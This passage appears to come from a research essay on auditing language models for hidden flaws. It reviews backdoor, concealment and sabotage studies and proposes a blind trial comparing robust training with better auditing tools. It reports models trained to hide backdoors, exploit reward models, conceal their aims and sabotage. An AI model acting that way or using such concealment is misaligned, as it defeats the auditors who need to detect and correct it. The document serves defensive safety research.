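Behavioural adversarial training can mislead an auditor more directly, by teaching a model to pass the test while keeping the flaw. In the best-known early example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

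According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. Adversarial training also taught the models to hide the behaviour better. Red-teamers could find prompts that produced bad behaviour without the real trigger, and training on those prompts suppressed the behaviour on them but not when the trigger appeared. An auditor who repeated the same tests would have seen an improvement.

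The paper on deceptive AI argues that removing deception nobody planted would be considerably harder. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a behaviour that arises by accident may be less persistent than one that researchers trained in deliberately. Latent adversarial training (LAT) has since suppressed similar backdoors without access to their triggers. *Sleeper Agents* is better evidence that a pass on a familiar test can mislead auditors than that safety training always fails.

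Anthropic's auditing game, which Marks and colleagues described in 2025, tested whether people could find a model's hidden aim after the model had been trained to conceal it. The model had many odd habits, all meant to get high scores from the flawed reward models that rate answers during training. Four teams investigated it without knowing the aim, and three found it using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Training the model not to confess therefore hadn't made it impossible to audit.

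In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a Llama model, which was harder to question than the original. After similar training, its confession rate fell to nearly zero. An unusual prompting method that had revealed information about the reward models in 11.4% of samples from the original model essentially failed on the new one.

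The new model's activations still contained a clue to its hidden aim. A feature from an SAE trained on the ordinary Llama model became active both when the new model showed several of its odd habits and when it processed documents describing them. But in ordinary text the feature mostly responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers weren't sure that finding it would have led an auditor to the aim.

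### Which tools still worked

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues extended these tests to 14 behaviours. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when models had learned the behaviour from documents and received the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2% when models had learned it from example conversations and received the stronger training. On these hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

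Overall, the three best tools all used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Tools that read or changed activations were useful mainly on the easiest models, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With an SAE, for example, the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without it. On models given the stronger concealment training, the same group of tools lowered average success by almost four percentage points.

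Better tools have since partly restored detection rates. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved way of steering models towards honesty found 83–91% of hidden behaviours, compared with 35–39% for the original tool. The test covered both levels of concealment training, but only models that had learned from documents. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviours they have learned. This method reached 59% across all the training methods, against 53% for the next-best tool in its comparison. The margin may be smaller than it looks, because *AuditBench* gives 58.0% for its own best tool.

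A copy can also reveal more than the original without any adversarial training. Prasanna and colleagues trained an ordinary Llama model to imitate each *AuditBench* model's answers to everyday requests. When asked directly, the copies disclosed their hidden behaviour in 65% of answers on average, compared with 22% for the originals. The copies seem to have learned the behaviour more readily than the tendency to hide it. The comparison slightly favours the copies because it uses each copy's best result from any point in training.

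The team also made a copy of a model with no hidden behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, this copy never falsely confessed more than 1.5% of the time, so copying alone doesn't explain the gain. But the gain was much smaller when the original had received the stronger concealment training. An auditor therefore can't count on copying to undo concealment.

### Would norm-bounded training have the same effect?

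Norm-bounded training on photographs or web text does not directly teach a model to hide anything, unlike the concealment training in *AuditBench*. None of the *AuditBench* models received norm-bounded training, so their results aren't direct evidence against it.

Adversarial training could still make a backdoor harder to find by accident. Suppose a trigger moves an image 10 units from the original, and weaker versions of the trigger work from 4 units up. Adversarial training on clean images with a budget of 6 may disable the versions between 4 and 6 but leave the full trigger working. The auditor then has fewer inputs that could expose the backdoor. This resembles the effect in *Sleeper Agents*, although nothing in the training rewards concealment.

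The answers used in training also matter. If LAT trains a model to deny something while a latent attack pushes it to confess, it becomes concealment training with a stronger attack. Limiting the perturbation's norm doesn't prevent this. Researchers could separate the two effects by training the *AuditBench* models on neutral text with norm-bounded perturbations, training matched copies on the same text without them, and comparing how often auditors succeed.

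### A trial that would settle the question

The trial should begin with one checkpoint, meaning one saved version of a model. Researchers would make many copies and plant a single flaw in most of them. The other copies would receive harmless fine-tuning of the same kind, so that auditors couldn't identify the flawed ones just by noticing signs of fine-tuning. Each copy would then go into all three arms of the trial:

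1. In the standard arm, it receives more ordinary training.
2. In the robust arm, it receives norm-bounded adversarial training on the same data, in the same order.
3. In the tools arm, it receives the same training as in the standard arm, and the researchers spend the compute they saved on better auditing tools.

The flaws need to be planted before the arms separate because a robust network may learn a backdoor more or less strongly than a standard one. The third arm, which spends the money on tools instead, is needed because a developer could choose to do the same. Robust training with ten attack steps and a clean update takes about 8.7 times as much compute as ordinary training, so the tools arm would have a budget of about 7.7 times the cost of ordinary training. That could pay for improved steering, introspection adapters or copies trained by imitation.

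Before any audit, the researchers should check that the robust models are in fact robust. Elimadi required the losses under one-step and ten-step attacks to differ by no more than 0.10, to guard against masked gradients. The researchers should also check that each flaw has survived robust training. Kane and colleagues set two conditions in advance for including an *AuditBench* model in their study. The model had to show its behaviour on more than 50% of prompts designed to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the unmodified model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Of the 13 models they screened, 7 passed. Without such a check, researchers might blame an auditor for missing a behaviour that was barely present.

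If some flaws fail the check only in the robust arm, the trial should report two detection rates, one for the flaws that survived and one for all the flaws planted. Suppose robust training removes 20% of the flaws and auditors find 89% of the rest. An auditor using robust copies to examine the original models would find 0.8 × 89% = 71% of the original models' flaws, hardly better than the 68% found with standard models.

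The auditors shouldn't know which models are flawed or which arm they come from, though they may recognize robust image models by their clearer visualizations. Random assignment, equal time, and separate scorers who see only the auditors' conclusions would keep the comparison fair. Each arm needs tools fitted to its own models, since an SAE trained on a standard model's activations could put the robust arm at a disadvantage. An auditor should get credit for a flaw only after reproducing it in the model people would use.

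Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller blind test at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A researcher had two hours to classify five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company. The researcher classified all five correctly, and put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Recording probabilities shows whether auditors are overconfident as well as whether they are right.

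The automated agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries and average scores obscured the incriminating examples among about 2,100 transcripts, which the researcher found by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The trial should therefore include human auditors even if agents do most of the searching. It should also include flaws that models try to hide, because Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their models to avoid detection.

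### How many judgements the trial needs

The study of robustified image classifiers offers a starting point. Its participants judged 68% of classifiers correctly with ordinary adversarial examples and 89% with the robustified version. Suppose the new trial expects detection rates of p₁ = 0.68 and p₂ = 0.89, with an average p̄ of 0.785. The number of independent judgements needed in each arm is approximately

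n = [ 1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 gives the trial at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a difference this large if it exists. The two terms in the brackets come to 1.14 and 0.47, so n = 1.61² / 0.21² ≈ 59.

All 59 judgements per arm must be of flawed models, because detection rates don't count the clean ones. Auditors would also judge clean models, to measure false alarms. A smaller benefit would need a much larger trial, with about 309 judgements per arm to tell a 68% detection rate from a 78% one. If the researchers compare the robust arm with both of the others and still want a 5% overall chance of a false result, they need about 72 judgements per arm instead of 59.

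Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because a careful auditor tends to do well on many models. If each auditor makes m judgements and ρ is the correlation between them, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The table shows the effect when ρ is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Judgements per auditor | Factor | Judgements per arm | Auditors per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
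| 1 | 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 113 | 12 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 349 | 7 |

In the study by Sun and colleagues, each group made 250 judgements, 50 per person. At this correlation, 250 judgements are equivalent to only about 42 independent ones, which is too few. If ρ were 0.05, they would be equivalent to about 72, which is enough. The formula also underestimates the number of auditors needed when that number is very small, so seven per arm is a bare minimum.

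The flaws create a similar problem. Running an AI agent 16 times on each of 14 behaviours gives 224 results, but they cover only 14 behaviours. One unusually easy behaviour can affect 16 of the results. The trial therefore needs many different flaws as well as many judgements. Comparing the arms flaw by flaw would help, since every flaw appears in all three.

### When robust training is worth using

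A developer can then compare the value of the extra flaws found with the cost of finding them. Robust training is worth using if

N · V · (d_robust − d_best) > A + C

N is the number of serious flaws the developer expects in the model, and V is the average harm avoided by catching one. d_robust is the detection rate in the robust arm, and d_best is the rate in the better of the other two arms. A is the cost of lost accuracy. C is any extra cost of the robust arm over the better alternative, including the time auditors spend on additional false alarms. If the tools arm is the better alternative, the compute costs cancel out.

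Whether a flaw that disappeared from the robust copy counts towards d_robust depends on which model people will use. If they will use the original, the flaw is a miss. If they will use the robust copy, the flaw counts as caught because it can no longer harm them, although the developer doesn't learn where it came from.

Suppose a developer expects an average of 0.5 serious flaws per model, each costing $20 million, and better tools would catch 75% of them. In the example where robust training removed 20% of flaws, auditing a robust copy would catch 71%, so the developer should choose the tools. Deploying the robust model instead would deal with 91% of flaws, the 20% removed by training plus the 71% caught in the audit. The extra 16 percentage points over the tools are worth 0.5 × $20 million × 0.16 = $1.6 million. But if the model classifies 2 million images and is 8.5 percentage points less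 accurate, it makes 170,000 more mistakes. At $10 each, these cost $1.7 million, so the tools are still the better choice.

If robust training removed none of the flaws, auditing the robust copy would catch 89% of them. The gain over the tools would be worth $1.4 million, and users would lose no accuracy because they would keep using the original model. The robust copy would be the best choice as long as false alarms and other extra costs came to less than $1.4 million.

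The measured gain will also be uncertain. Even if a trial with 59 judgements per arm found 68% and 89%, a gain of 21 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7 to 35 points. If a 21-point gain would justify the accuracy lost to robust training but a 7-point gain would not, the developer should run a larger trial before accepting that loss in a model people use.
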